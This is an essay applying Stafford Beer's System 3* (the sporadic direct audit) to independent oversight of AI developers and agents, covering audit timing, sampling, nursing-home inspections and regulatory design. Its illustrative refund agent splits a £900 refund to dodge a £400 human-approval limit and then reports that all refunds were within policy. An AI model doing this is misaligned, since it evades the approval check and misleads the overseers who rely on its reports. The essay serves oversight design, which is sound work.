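# Stafford Beer's System 3 and System 3*: the sporadic audit as a model for independent AI oversight

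## What System 3 and System 3* do in Beer's model

The viable system model (VSM) describes the functions that any organisation or organism needs to keep existing independently. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British operations researcher who founded management cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisations), developed it over some thirty years. The model has five interacting parts, numbered Systems 1 to 5. System 3 oversees present operations as a whole. System 3* (read "three star") is the channel System 3 uses to examine the work directly from time to time, outside routine reporting. Anyone who has to judge an artificial intelligence developer from outside must also decide how far to trust the developer's regular account of itself, which makes System 3* a candidate model for independent audits.

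Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, traces the viable system model (VSM) to an army unit of 180 young soldiers that he ran as a psychologist in 1947 and 1948, and later to his work in the steel industry. He wanted to know what makes a system "capable of independent existence" and concluded that five subsystems are necessary and sufficient, whether the system is a human body, a firm or a state. He accepted that nobody can prove such a model and pointed instead to the many cases where its structure had held. Most of these were consultancies or student projects, and nobody had kept a systematic archive of them, so the VSM is more a much-used diagnostic tool than a tested theory. Espejo and Gill, in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, report extensive use in companies and public bodies but little recognition among managers at large, partly because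 the ideas are hard to grasp intuitively.

### Variety and the five systems

Beer's model depends on a measure of complexity called variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. *Brain of the Firm* (1972, second edition 1981) illustrates it with light bulbs. Five bulbs, each on or off, can show 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 patterns, and forty bulbs can show more than a trillion.

The law of requisite variety, formulated by the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the situation it has to control. Suppose each of the 32 patterns is a different disturbance, and each would lead to a different outcome if the manager always responded the same way. A manager with two responses can at best cut the outcomes to 16, and one with four to 8. To get the same acceptable outcome every time, the manager needs 32 responses. A manager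 with fewer can reduce the incoming variety, for example by summarising it, or amplify the variety of the response, for example by delegating.

System 1 consists of the units that do what the organisation exists to do, such as the classes in a school or the stores of a supermarket chain. Each unit has its own management and is itself a viable system with the same five parts, and the whole organisation sits inside a larger viable system. Beer calls this nesting recursion. System 2 stops the units from disrupting one another. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a set of talks recorded in 1994, Beer gives the school timetable as a nearly perfect example, because it keeps five hundred pupils from turning up at one room and no teacher he had met felt victimised by it. System 4 deals with the outside world and the future through work such as market research. System 5 sets policy and decides what the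 organisation is. These systems are not departments, and senior managers usually take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5 at once.

### System 3 and the limit on its power

In his 1994 talk, after drawing only Systems 1 and 2, Beer remarked that nobody on the board yet knew what was happening everywhere. Unit heads know their own units and perhaps something about neighbouring ones. System 3 supplies the overall view, which allows decisions that no single unit could reach. Beer's extreme example is closing a profitable unit because the same money would earn more in a different mix. More ordinarily, System 3 allocates money, people and plant to the units, whose heads answer for how they use them.

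An overall view also gives managers more chances to meddle. Beer thought most management trouble came from people intervening in things they should have left alone or did not understand. His law of cohesion limits such intervention. In the plain 1994 version, management restricts the variety of the units as far as the identity of the whole requires, "and no more". Decisions then belong at the most junior level that has the information to make them. Beer compares this to breathing, which the body normally runs without conscious thought, although a person who sees a bus about to leave can gulp in air on purpose.

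The formal version of the law, which Beer reprinted from *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), is an equation in which the unit variety accessible to System 3 at one level of recursion equals the combined variety of the managing systems at the level below. Only the plain version includes the restraint, as a rule of conduct. A manager who wants to interfere can always argue that cohesion demands it, and neither version provides a measurement that would settle the argument.

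### Why reports and commands fall short

Managers cannot exercise System 3's oversight through reports alone, partly because there is too much to report. Beer gives the example of a manager who has ten colleagues, can meet only two of them at a time, and spends ten minutes explaining each hour of work. Each pair gets two minutes of explanation for sixty minutes of activity, a reduction of 30 to 1. This is the loss among equals who mean well, and Beer adds that even the most innocent people sometimes have political motives for communicating badly. Summaries lose more information, since averaging a thousand figures removes their spread and any trend over time. Commands from managers also lose detail. An order to cut all costs by 10 per cent carries almost none of the detail of the work it applies to.

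Longer reports would ease the shortage of information, but they would do little about the other difficulty, which is that routine reporting compares events with a predetermined model of normal working. Beer argues that a unit's regulatory machinery cannot represent what is not routine. A report can therefore be prompt, accurate and complete by its own standards and still omit something important because it falls outside that model.

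Beer's irresponsible cost-cutter shows how this happens. Suppose a division produces 50 units, could produce 100 with its present resources, and could produce 200 if it developed them properly. Its productivity, which Beer defines as actual output over present capability, is 0.5. A new manager lets skilled people go and shelves research, so capability falls to 60 and output to 48. Productivity rises to 0.8, and this year's profits probably rise too. Beer's remedy was a second ratio, capability over potential, which here drops from 0.5 to 0.3. This remedy works well, but only for damage that somebody has already thought to measure.

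### Six channels and the First Axiom

Beer drew each unit's dealings with its environment horizontally and the links that hold the units together vertically. *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985) lists six vertical channels. Two are command channels, usually read as one for binding rules and one for resources and accountability. System 2 and System 3* are two more. The last two are the operational links between units, as when one department of a steelworks passes metal to the next, and the connections between the units' environments. Some summaries of the model include the alarm signal among the six, but Beer's 1985 list does not.

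The First Axiom of Management, in the wording Beer reprinted from *The Heart of Enterprise*, equates the sum of "horizontal variety disposed by n operational elements" with the sum of the vertical variety on "the six vertical components of corporate cohesion". The six channels together must therefore match the full range of what the units can do. If System 2 and System 3* are weak, the other four must carry more. The extra load is most likely to fall on command, since managers can always issue more rules and demand more approvals, and the units then lose autonomy that a better design would have left them.

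Beer's axiom equates varieties, but in practice he did not count them. By 1994 he was content to judge by eye, for example that three men with a planning board cannot schedule a whole steelworks. Beer also reports a more theoretical doubt from Ashby, who was happy to apply his law to the capacity of channels but not to whole blocks of variety set against each other, as the axiom does. Beer answered with an example from psychiatry, Ashby's own field. Mental illnesses have a vast number of names but only a handful of treatments, and the extra names do not help anyone manage the illness. The example makes it plausible that a mismatch between blocks does harm, but it does not show that anyone can add up the two sides. The axiom is more useful as advice on where to look when an organisation is under strain than as an equation to calculate.

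### System 3*

Beer wrote in 1985 that the System 3* channel represents "sporadic" and "high-variety intervention in actual operations", with audit as a typical case. "Sporadic" means that the examination happens occasionally rather than continuously. "High-variety" means that whoever carries it out sees the work in detail rather than through categories chosen beforehand. The channel also runs directly to the operations, whereas ordinary reports come up through the unit's management.

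An organisation has to trade the frequency of its audits against their detail. Examining everything in full all the time would require a management about as large as the operation and would leave the units no meaningful autonomy. Because the audits are rare, they can be detailed, but they will miss some of what happens in between. How much they miss depends on how often they take place and how long the trouble lasts.

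In the 1994 talk, Beer says an audit might examine finance, the management of people or electric motors. He also says that System 3 calls for these audits and gives System 3* its authority. System 3* therefore serves the organisation's own senior management, unlike an auditor who answers to outsiders.

In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer modelled Systems 1 to 3 on the autonomic nervous system, which keeps the inside of the body stable without conscious thought. It has two branches, which serve most of the same organs and largely oppose each other. For example, one centre in the brain stem speeds the heart up and a separate one slows it down. The sympathetic branch corresponds to System 2. The parasympathetic branch, whose main nerve runs from the brain stem to the heart, lungs and gut, is the forerunner of System 3*.

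Beer's firm behaves in a similar way when the board calls for a major effort. The units respond, System 2 coordinates them, and activity builds. Meanwhile, a second loop picks up signs of strain, such as production rates above their normal upper limits, dangerous levels of overtime, and inspection procedures that become unstable because people are rushing too much. System 3 then has reason to damp the activity before it harms the firm.

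Later in the same book, Beer describes the loop differently. Senior managers use it to question a division's operations directly, which he calls "a kind of internal audit", neither simply financial nor necessarily done in an office. He argues that the command line carries only the divisions' own information added together, that System 2 carries information in stereotyped form, and that direct access gets round both limits. The two descriptions do not quite fit. Overtime levels and production rates are standing measures of low variety, much like the contents of a modern dashboard, whereas managers start an internal audit when they have a question. The word "sporadic" in the 1985 definition settles the matter in favour of the audit. In the earlier account, however, direct access took place "under the local supervision of the divisional directorate", so Beer did not picture auditors who excluded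 the unit's managers.

### Safety, and what System 3* is not

A discussion of safety in the 1994 talk shows how the channels divide a single concern. When an audience member raised safety standards, Beer first said that they had to come from the ethos at the very top. Others then placed safety law on the command line, because it is binding, and safety checks on System 3*. Beer agreed with both, but said they had missed the most obvious answer, System 2. Workers who move between sections need hard hats wherever rocks may fall, so the whole company needs a common understanding of safe practice. Suppose a quarry is subject to the law, its sections have agreed on hard hats and its monthly return records full compliance, but the night shift doesn't wear them. Somebody has to visit the night shift to find this out, and that is the role of System 3*.

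System 2 and System 3* are easy to confuse because both run alongside the line of command and take their authority from System 3. System 2 works all the time and in standard terms, and the units use it as a service. For example, a teacher who needs to see the dentist can use the school timetable to find a colleague with a free period to cover the class, but the timetable doesn't show whether the lesson was any good.

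Continuous monitoring is closer to routine reporting than to a System 3* audit, even when it bypasses local managers. A sensor on every machine sends data constantly, but only about what its designers chose to measure. An auditor can still use monitoring data for System 3* work by opening the full log, noticing an odd entry and tracing it back to the shop floor.

Beer's model also includes an alarm, which he calls the algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It starts in the operations and rises through the levels towards System 5, with its own filter so that System 3 does not absorb it during ordinary business. An alarm can reveal trouble long before the next audit, but it depends on criteria that someone has set in advance, whereas an audit can find trouble that no one set criteria for. Events in the operations set off an alarm, while System 3 decides to send in an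 audit.

Beer wrote in 1985 that the VSM has no "correct" interpretation, only more or less useful ones, but that some interpretations spoil its power to account for viability. He thought this was most likely to happen with Systems 2 and 3*. People called System 2 the office function, which annoyed him because offices do much more than damp clashes between units. His 1985 note does not describe the corresponding mistake for System 3*, but the definition suggests one, which is to treat an inspection as an audit when it follows a fixed checklist on a date everyone knows and ends in a standard form for head office. Such an inspection keeps very little of an audit's variety.

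## When a sporadic direct audit finds what reports miss

Directness, irregular timing and high variety are separate properties of an audit, and each makes up for a different weakness of routine reporting. For example, an inspector who arrives on a known date with a checklist sees the workplace at first hand, but the unit has had time to prepare and the inspector has no room to follow up surprises.

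### What each property adds

A direct audit bypasses the filtering in a unit's routine report. The unit's own managers write that report, so System 3 can't learn from it what they leave out, misjudge or never hear about. In a review covering 2005 to 2014, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the government's clinical quality measures for nursing homes used data reported by the homes themselves. The responsible agency had begun to audit those data but had no clear plans to continue. An inspector on the ward can look at a resident's bedsores instead of reading the home's count of them.

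Auditors can visit a site and still see only what their hosts show them. *Epidemiological accountability*, a study of how philanthropists audit global health work, quotes a grantee whose funder sent someone to check a report. The visitor asked to meet the people named in it, and the grantee "took them around to about thirteen major partners", including officials, journalists and members of parliament. A visit like this can expose an invented meeting, but it is much less likely to find a partner whom the grantee left out because the work had gone badly.

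Auditing at irregular times keeps a unit from preparing for the visit. Beer's word "sporadic" only requires audits to be occasional, which would allow a visit on the first Monday of every March. But a unit that knows the date can catch up on its paperwork, bring in extra staff and put off risky work until the auditors have gone.

A direct audit with high variety can pick up problems that a report has no category for. Suppose an auditor goes to a warehouse to check the fire exits and notices drivers signing safety checks for lorries that have not come back yet. The monthly report on fire exits has no column for this, and a surprise inspector who only filled in the same report would not record it either. The auditor needs the time and authority to stop checking fire exits and investigate the safety checks.

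Beer thought that someone who knew the VSM could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so. He said such people often found trouble that others had hidden out of embarrassment or self-interest, because danger points "tend to signal themselves". He was recalling his successes as a consultant, and could not count the hidden problems he had missed.

### Announced and unannounced audits

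Announcing audits can make a fault less likely to be found, because the unit has time to hide it. The numbers here are illustrative and not Beer's. Suppose a machine runs all year without its safety guard, and auditors make four announced visits, each with a 0.5 chance of catching the fault. They find it with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If the unit uses the notice to refit the guard before most visits, and the chance per visit drops to 0.1, the probability of finding the fault falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

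Under an unannounced schedule, each week has a 1 in 13 chance of an audit, regardless of earlier weeks, for an average of four audits a year. If the catch rate stays at 0.5, the chance of discovery is 0.5/13 in any one week and 1 − (1 − 0.5/13)⁵², or about 87 per cent, over the year.

| Schedule | Catch rate per audit | Chance of finding the fault in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four announced audits, no preparation | 0.5 | 94% |
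| Four announced audits, some preparation | 0.4 | 87% |
| Four announced audits, heavy preparation | 0.1 | 34% |
| Unannounced, 1 in 13 chance each week | 0.5 | 87% |

Irregular timing alone therefore lowers the detection rate by seven percentage points, because the number of audits now varies and in about 8 per cent of years the unit gets one audit or none. Auditors would need to average about 5.4 visits a year to get back to 94 per cent. Surprise is worthwhile only if preparation would push the catch rate of announced audits below about 0.40. It helps little with a crack in the foundations, which nobody can hide, but a great deal with a missing guard that someone can refit in ten minutes.

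One compromise is to audit in one randomly chosen week of each quarter. The unit then always gets four audits a year, but if the auditors come in the second week of a quarter, it knows they won't return during the remaining eleven weeks.

US nursing homes reduce their effort when an inspection is unlikely. State agencies must inspect each home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so homes can guess roughly when to expect them. The paper uses an index of each home's effort, built from daily payroll records and patient assessments. Effort declined over the first 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check on corrections, and then stayed low until the next inspection became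 likely. Patients' four-week survival followed the same pattern. A one standard deviation rise in effort was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality.

Differences in patients' health don't seem to explain the pattern, because Gandhi and colleagues found no detectable change over the inspection cycle in the survival predicted by patients' earlier health. Homes in states with shorter cycles also raised their effort sooner, which supports the view that the risk of inspection drives the pattern.

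The researchers used a simulation to compare inspection schedules. In their model, the threat of inspection under the present system saves 886 lives a year. Making the dates unpredictable, without adding inspections, would raise that by 10 per cent, as much as carrying out 10 per cent more inspections. This is because effort rises quickly with the first small risk of inspection and then levels off, so a modest risk every week produces more effort than a high risk in a few weeks. But regulators would have 2.7 per cent less information about the homes in an average week. Perfectly regular inspections would save 12.9 per cent fewer lives than the present system and add less than 1 per cent to the regulators' information.

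The missing guard was a fixed fault that auditors either found or missed, but nursing homes adjust their work to the risk of inspection, so unpredictable dates can improve care even in weeks without a visit. It is uncertain how far this applies to audits by an organisation's own management, because nursing home inspectors publish their findings and homes that fail to correct the problems can lose public contracts. The surprise also ends soon after inspectors arrive. Staffing jumps on the first day and stays high for about four days of a visit that lasts about five, probably because homes call in extra people.

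### How many records to open

Auditors with direct access still cannot read everything. If 1 per cent of an organisation's records are faulty, an auditor who reads a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 raises this to 95 per cent. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a hospital's files as for an AI company's far larger logs.

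These figures assume that the auditor draws the records at random and recognises every fault. An auditor who recognises only half of the faulty records has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. The calculation does not apply if the unit chooses the records, or if auditors save time by reading only the records at a few sites. Suppose that all the faulty records come from one of 100 equally large warehouses. An auditor who reads 100 records at each of three randomly chosen warehouses has only a 3 per cent chance of finding any, whereas 300 drawn from the whole archive would still give a 95 per cent chance. Either way, the sample omits anything that was never recorded.

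The calculation for repeated audits has a similar weakness, since it assumes that each audit has an independent 0.5 chance of finding the fault. Auditors who use the same method may miss a fault for the same reason every time. In the extreme case, their method can only ever reveal the same half of all faults. Four audits then have a 50 per cent chance of finding a given fault instead of 94 per cent, and forty audits would do no better. Changing the auditors and their questions helps more than sending the same people again. The dates also have to stay unpredictable, because if auditors never come in August, those being audited can learn that August is safe.

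The fault in the example also lasted all year. A four-week fault that starts at a random moment has only about a 15 per cent chance of being found under either schedule, even if the unit does not prepare. If the unit can choose when to cut corners, it can do so for four weeks between announced audits and avoid discovery altogether.

### Second-order auditing in Colombia

Work applying Beer's model to auditing has no measurements like those from nursing homes, and most of its evidence comes from people who took part. The largest attempt was a project that ran from 1995 to 1998 in Colombia's national audit office, the Contraloría General de la República. Espejo and colleagues (2001) explained the thinking behind it in *Auditing as the dissolution of corruption*. They rejected the view that "control is achieved through inspections and information alone" and argued that effective control means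 self-control and good communication. They attributed corruption partly to fragmented communication and proposed to remedy it with a recursive state, in which public bodies at every level could control themselves.

This led to second-order auditing, which aims to detect possible faults in the internal controls of audited bodies. *Second-order auditing practices* (Reyes, 2001) describes how the practice developed over three and a half years. A conventional auditor might look for an invoice that an agency had paid twice, whereas a second-order auditor asks whether the agency would have noticed the double payment itself. This approach is attractive because of requisite variety. One office cannot match the variety of a whole state by looking for individual irregularities, but it may be able to judge whether each public body has a working System 3 and System 3* of its own.

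*Using VSM to develop an approach to strengthen the Colombian public sector* (Hoverstadt, 2000) is a practitioner's account of what was probably a later stage of the same reform. The World Bank sponsored the work. Conventional auditing had failed partly because of the scale of the problems. The team wrote a handbook and trained around 800 auditors in about nine months, on a very small budget. A political backlash followed, and the politicians who had commissioned the work ended up in other posts. The approach survived in parts of the public sector and, by Hoverstadt's account, was still delivering results several years later.

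The number of auditors trained gives a fair idea of the scale. Hoverstadt's statement that the approach "worked well" is his own judgement, and he gives no count of irregularities found or money saved. Bula (2004) is more guarded in *Observations on the development of cybernetic ideas in Colombia*, which reviews ten years of projects influenced by Beer, including the one at the audit office. Bula describes both failure and success and warns that people are poor at seeing cause and effect in such complex social processes. Later reforms make lasting effects even harder to trace. According to the OECD, a constitutional reform in 2019 gave the office power to issue warnings while public projects are still under way, which is closer to Beer's alarm signal than to a sporadic audit.

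Colombia therefore provides no test of surprise visits, and the reformers doubted that inspection alone would be enough. Their method still needs some direct checking. An agency's staff may ignore its excellent written procedure for approving invoices. A second-order auditor who reads only the procedure will approve it, but one who also checks 300 randomly chosen invoices has a good chance of discovering that staff don't follow it.

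### Sarbanes-Oxley and the evidence of questions

The United States also made internal controls subject to audit through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and, at larger companies, requires an outside auditor to attest to them. Leonard (2005), in *A Viable System Model Analysis of the Sarbanes-Oxley Legislation*, compared the scope of compliance with that of a VSM diagnosis and concluded that compliance puts too little emphasis on planning for the future and on identity and coherence, the work of Systems 4 and 5. Beer's irresponsible cost-cutter could pass such an audit, since a division can account accurately for its money while dismantling its research.

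Leonard's analysis compares two frameworks and does not measure how companies fared under the Act. The Act was meant to make company accounts trustworthy, so it is hardly a defect that it does not assess everything a company needs to survive. The criticism applies more to directors or investors who treat compliance as proof that a company is healthy overall. Others would rather narrow the Act's demands than widen them. Cunningham (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that a reassessment was overdue, especially of the outside auditor's attestation, and that accurate financial reporting should come first again.

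Leonard also drew on research into enquiry, the practice of asking people questions and using their answers as audit evidence. That research indicated that auditors need information about an organisation's plans and its ability to keep its identity while conditions change, and that historical financial records cannot adequately supply it. Enquiry can have very high variety, because a person can mention something that nobody thought to put on a form. But the answers come from the people under audit, who may be mistaken or have something to hide. *Strengthening and Enriching Audit Practice* notes that auditors have typically regarded enquiry as subjective and questioned its reliability.

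Several authors, beginning with Bradshaw and Leonard in 1991, proposed the VSM as a remedy. The model can show an auditor which functions to ask about and whose answers should agree. For example, if a production manager says that two units never compete for the same crane, the clerk who takes the bookings can confirm or contradict it. *Strengthening and Enriching Audit Practice* adds a network analysis that identifies "decision leaders" and relates them to the five systems, which could help an auditor decide whom to question. These methods make enquiry more orderly, but testing whether they also make it more accurate would require comparing VSM-guided and ordinary questioning in organisations with known faults.

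### Distrust and micromanagement

Surprise audits can also do harm. Staff who expect them may write their records for the auditor and hide honest mistakes, and managers who can inspect any part of the work may start to run all of it. Espejo (2001), in *Auditing as a trust creation process*, considered trust a necessary condition for the new kind of auditing in Colombia. Trust lets people achieve more together and reduces the complexity each person has to deal with. For example, a manager who trusts a unit can leave most of its work unexamined. Beer's own views partly support this objection to surprise audits. *The Viable Systems Model* (Walker, 1991), a guide for co-operatives, reports that Beer considered managerial authority a very crude solution and wanted everyone in a business to have as much autonomy as possible.

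Beer insisted that autonomy "does not mean zero interference". Surprise audits are easier to reconcile with trust if they are rare, the units have openly agreed to them in principle, and they examine the work rather than look for someone to blame.

Audits detect almost as much when the units have openly agreed to them, as long as the dates stay secret. The units can know that audits will happen, what the auditors may look at and who will read the findings. They can also agree that each unit's own managers will fix its ordinary faults, which gives System 3 less excuse to take over.

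An audit aimed at the work asks why the guard was off the machine before asking who removed it. The machine may jam when the guard is on. People then have less reason to hide the problem. But removing all consequences would weaken the audit, since nursing homes probably make an effort before inspections partly because bad findings have consequences. Management could penalize only concealment and treat the fault itself as something to fix.

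The chance of detection falls most when audits are rare. If unannounced audits come once a year on average, with a 1 in 52 chance each week and a catch rate of 0.5, the chance of discovering within a year that the guard is missing falls from 87 to 39 per cent. Even if auditors never overlooked anything, the chance would be only 64 per cent, because more than a third of years would have no audit. At the 0.5 catch rate, the machine would run without its guard for two years on average before an auditor noticed.

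## Whether an independent AI auditor can be a System 3*

The argument for giving AI oversight a System 3* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and systems that report on themselves filter what they report.
2. Oversight of AI relies largely on such reports.
3. Sporadic direct examination recovers some of what the reports leave out.
4. Therefore AI oversight needs a System 3*.

Even honest summaries filter information, because they leave out detail. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, add another problem. A manager can ask an agent to explain a decision, but Reed, Austria and colleagues note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that its plausible answer "has no necessary connection with the truth".

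Reed and colleagues also provide evidence for the second premise. They studied UK regulation of content platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. All four rely first on the regulated firm to identify its risks, adopt safeguards, monitor for failures and correct them. Supervisors mostly review events afterwards, using information the firm supplies. The third premise has support from outside AI, for example from nursing home inspectors who see the residents instead of the home's statistics.

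These premises don't fully support the conclusion. They show that overseers need some evidence that the overseen party did not write, but a whistleblower or a customer's complaint could also provide that. A System 3* examines the work directly on behalf of a System 3, which requests the examination and can act on the findings. AI oversight can therefore have a System 3* only where somebody fills the role of System 3.

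### Three levels of recursion

Beer advised anyone studying a system to look at the level of recursion below it and the level above it as well. With an AI developer in the middle, the level below is a business that puts AI agents to work, and the level above is a public authority that oversees developers. (The business is usually a customer of the developer and not a part of it, so the nesting is loose.)

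| | Business using AI agents | AI developer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Operations that agents help carry out, such as refunds | Teams that train, test and release models | The developers |
| System 3 | Managers who run these operations and set the agents' permissions | Senior managers in charge of present operations | The authority, if it has power over what developers do now |
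| Routine report | The agents' own summaries | The teams' test results and status reports | The developers' safety reports |
| Direct audit | Opening the agents' actual records and checking the results | Rerunning tests, reading raw logs and questioning staff | Examining models, records and staff inside the developers |

Suppose a shop's refund agent reports that it issued 412 refunds last week, all within policy. A manager who checks some of the payments might find that the agent split a £900 refund into three parts to stay below the £400 limit for human approval. The report was true by its own standard, because each payment was within policy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check it against policy and work out who was responsible, all of which the manager needs to do here.

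Beer's model fits this level least well. He required each System 1 unit to be a viable system itself, and an agent that starts up for one task and then stops is not viable. In the table, System 1 is therefore the whole refunds operation, including both people and agents.

An internal audit team at the developer can do the work of System 3*. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes system-level audits, which assess whether a company would detect and contain jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), not how often jailbreaks succeed. It also describes governance-level audits, which cover matters such as the board's oversight of dangerous capabilities and the accuracy of public disclosures, but can fail to reflect technical reality. System-level audits resemble System 3* because they examine operations. Auditing the board goes beyond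 the role of System 3*, which takes its authority from senior management and has none over the people above it.

A public authority might fit at the level of the AI industry, judging by a remark Beer made when his audience was discussing supermarkets. He said that Sainsbury's had no next level of recursion except its industry, and the same would be true of an AI developer. Beer also insisted that a higher level is more than the sum of the lower ones. For example, five developers might each pass an internal audit while relying on the same flawed safety test, and only someone who looked at all five would see how much depended on that test.

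### Whom the auditor serves

The main objection comes from Beer's own account, in which System 3 calls for the audit. An outside firm that management hires to examine its teams is therefore still management's channel, even if the firm is honest. This may serve the company very well, because managers learn what their teams' reports left out and can act on it quickly. But the public hears only what management passes on, so management can filter the findings just as the teams filtered their reports.

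*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in other fields, reaches a similar view without using the VSM. If a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". An auditor who reports to the public avoids management's filter but is not the company's System 3*, because the company's System 3 did not send the auditor and may ignore the findings.

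A defender of the model can reply that the auditor belongs to the next level up, as the public authority's System 3*, and that each developer still needs a System 3* of its own. This is consistent with Beer's nested structure, but it only works if the industry has a System 3, and modelling a group of competitors as one system does not make them a managed whole.

The authority would need at least some of the control over resources that System 3 has inside a firm. Regulators seldom fund AI companies, but permission is also a resource. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, an authority with the right powers can hold back the model until the developer runs the test, then send the auditor back to check. Reed and colleagues suggest giving regulators powers of this kind, including access to logs and the ability to suspend a system.

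Without such an authority, the auditor can still publish its findings. Customers, journalists or investors may then put pressure on the developer, and sometimes that will be enough. But in the VSM this pressure comes from the company's environment, and nobody is responsible for ensuring it. Beer had little faith in shareholders as overseers. He observed that most of them don't know what the business is about, and that managers in the huge firms where he had worked never mentioned them until the annual meeting was near.

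A formal power may not be enough either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. Ashby's law concerns effective variety. An authority that could legally block a model but would never dare to has fewer responses in practice than its statute allows, and developers will probably notice.

The authority also should not try to run the companies, which would go against Beer's law of cohesion. It could instead divide the work with them through second-order auditing, as Reyes described in Colombia. The authority's auditors could check whether each developer's internal audit works by examining some of the same records themselves. If internal audit found nothing in a week's logs and the outside auditors found three serious faults, the authority would know to investigate the internal audit next.

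### Whether regulators and companies share a purpose

Beer's System 3 and its units belong to one organisation, whose identity determines how much interference is justified. AI developers compete with one another, and some may want a regulator only to leave them alone, so it is hard to say what identity the regulator would be protecting.

In 1981 the systems theorist Werner Ulrich made a related criticism of Beer's work in Chile. Beer had advised Salvador Allende's government on managing a growing number of state-owned companies, until the military coup of 1973 ended the project. Espejo, who worked on it, describes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) how companies sent performance data over a telex network to a central computer, where software picked out significant changes and alerted managers, with a delay of a few days. Ulrich objected that a cybernetic design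 could make control more effective without settling whose purposes the control should serve. The problem is worse for AI because Chile's government owned the companies and could at least claim the right to set their purpose, while a regulator of private developers cannot.

Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Pérez Ríos (2025) cites this remark in *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* and adds that different observers may attribute different purposes to the same company. On Beer's view, an authority can look at what developers do, which is the point of a direct audit, and need not ask whether they sincerely share its aims. This is good advice for an auditor, but it leaves Ulrich's question open, because the authority cannot learn what a company ought to do by watching what it does.

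Espejo accepts that some criticisms of the Chilean project may have been fair. He also sees the VSM as more than an information system and writes of using it "to balance power between the government and companies". A balance of power suits regulation better than ordinary management does, but someone still has to decide what counts as balanced.

A more modest reply is that the two sides need to share only a narrow purpose. Competing airlines disagree about almost everything, but none of them gains when passengers become afraid to fly. AI developers might similarly agree that nobody should release a model without testing it for certain dangers, and the authority's System 3* would then cover little beyond that testing. Without even this agreement, the law can still compel an audit, but the auditors would be inspecting unwilling parties and would have to expect concealment.

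### Audits of fast-acting agents

Agents can do a lot of damage between audits. If a business's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a faulty update goes live the day after a quarterly audit, they will take about nine million actions before the next audit.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies, cites an argument that relying on an audit at one point in time puts overseers "in the wrong variety class". Janssen (2026) makes this argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, reasoning that such an audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He describes this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law, not a proof. Both papers limit the argument to audits that are the sole means of oversight.

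The objection defeats any plan to govern agents only by occasional audits, but Beer never proposed governing anything through System 3* alone.

Some actions need a check before they happen. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending emails to third parties, making financial transactions, changing live databases and deploying code. It concludes that reviewing such an action afterwards is structurally insufficient on its own when the action cannot be undone and the remaining risk is unacceptable. An auditor who arrives a month later cannot recall a confidential email, but can find out why the automatic check let it through and whether it let through others.

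The CASE paper unintentionally shows why fast monitoring still needs audits. In its reference design, software handles routine variation and passes unusual cases to people as a short account of what the agent intended, how it deviated and what remedy the software proposes. People see this account "rather than raw traces", the full step-by-step records. They could not keep up without something like it, but it is still another routine report. A System 3* would examine the raw traces behind some of these cases and behind some that the software never passed on.

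Telukunta and colleagues want to turn requisite variety into a condition that auditors can check. The variety of the human supervisors, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They concede that the agents' variety is hard to estimate precisely in a working business. For now, the inequality is more useful for checking whether supervisors are obviously overwhelmed than for certifying that they are not.

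### What VSM authors propose for AI

Authors who apply the VSM to AI have mostly used parts other than System 3*. Telukunta and colleagues single out two of Beer's devices, the alarm signal and recursion, as directly relevant to agent oversight. Their design uses recursion by training staff across the business to supervise the agents they own.

Pérez Ríos applies the model to AI's effects at levels from the individual to the planet and combines it with his own list of common organisational faults, which he calls pathologies. He wants decision-makers to use these as a shared vocabulary, as doctors use the names of diseases. System 3* is one of the functions that a diagnosis should check at each level.

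Others give AI a role within the model or use the model to think about AI. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) proposes using generative AI to help System 3 by automating repeatable parts of the internal assessment of research quality. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) draw on Beer's ideas of autonomy and recursion to discuss what artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) might involve.

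No published work seems to develop System 3* into a template for independent audits of AI developers. The three-level mapping is therefore an inference from Beer's definitions and cannot rely on his authority. Its validity depends on whether the roles in the table exist in practice.

### Five tests

Five tests can help decide whether a particular AI audit works as a System 3*. Most come from Beer's account, but the tests of timing and independence are stricter than his because an outside authority has more reason to expect concealment.

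The auditors need direct access to the work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents provide audit rights, independent review and access to incident records. Janssen warns, however, that even a well-structured record may be incomplete, curated or made in bad faith, so the auditors should choose which records to open and compare them with something the audited party could not have written, such as the bank's list of refunds. Telukunta and colleagues' assessment for companies would not meet this standard, because it accepts only documents as evidence and uses interviews just to find more of them.

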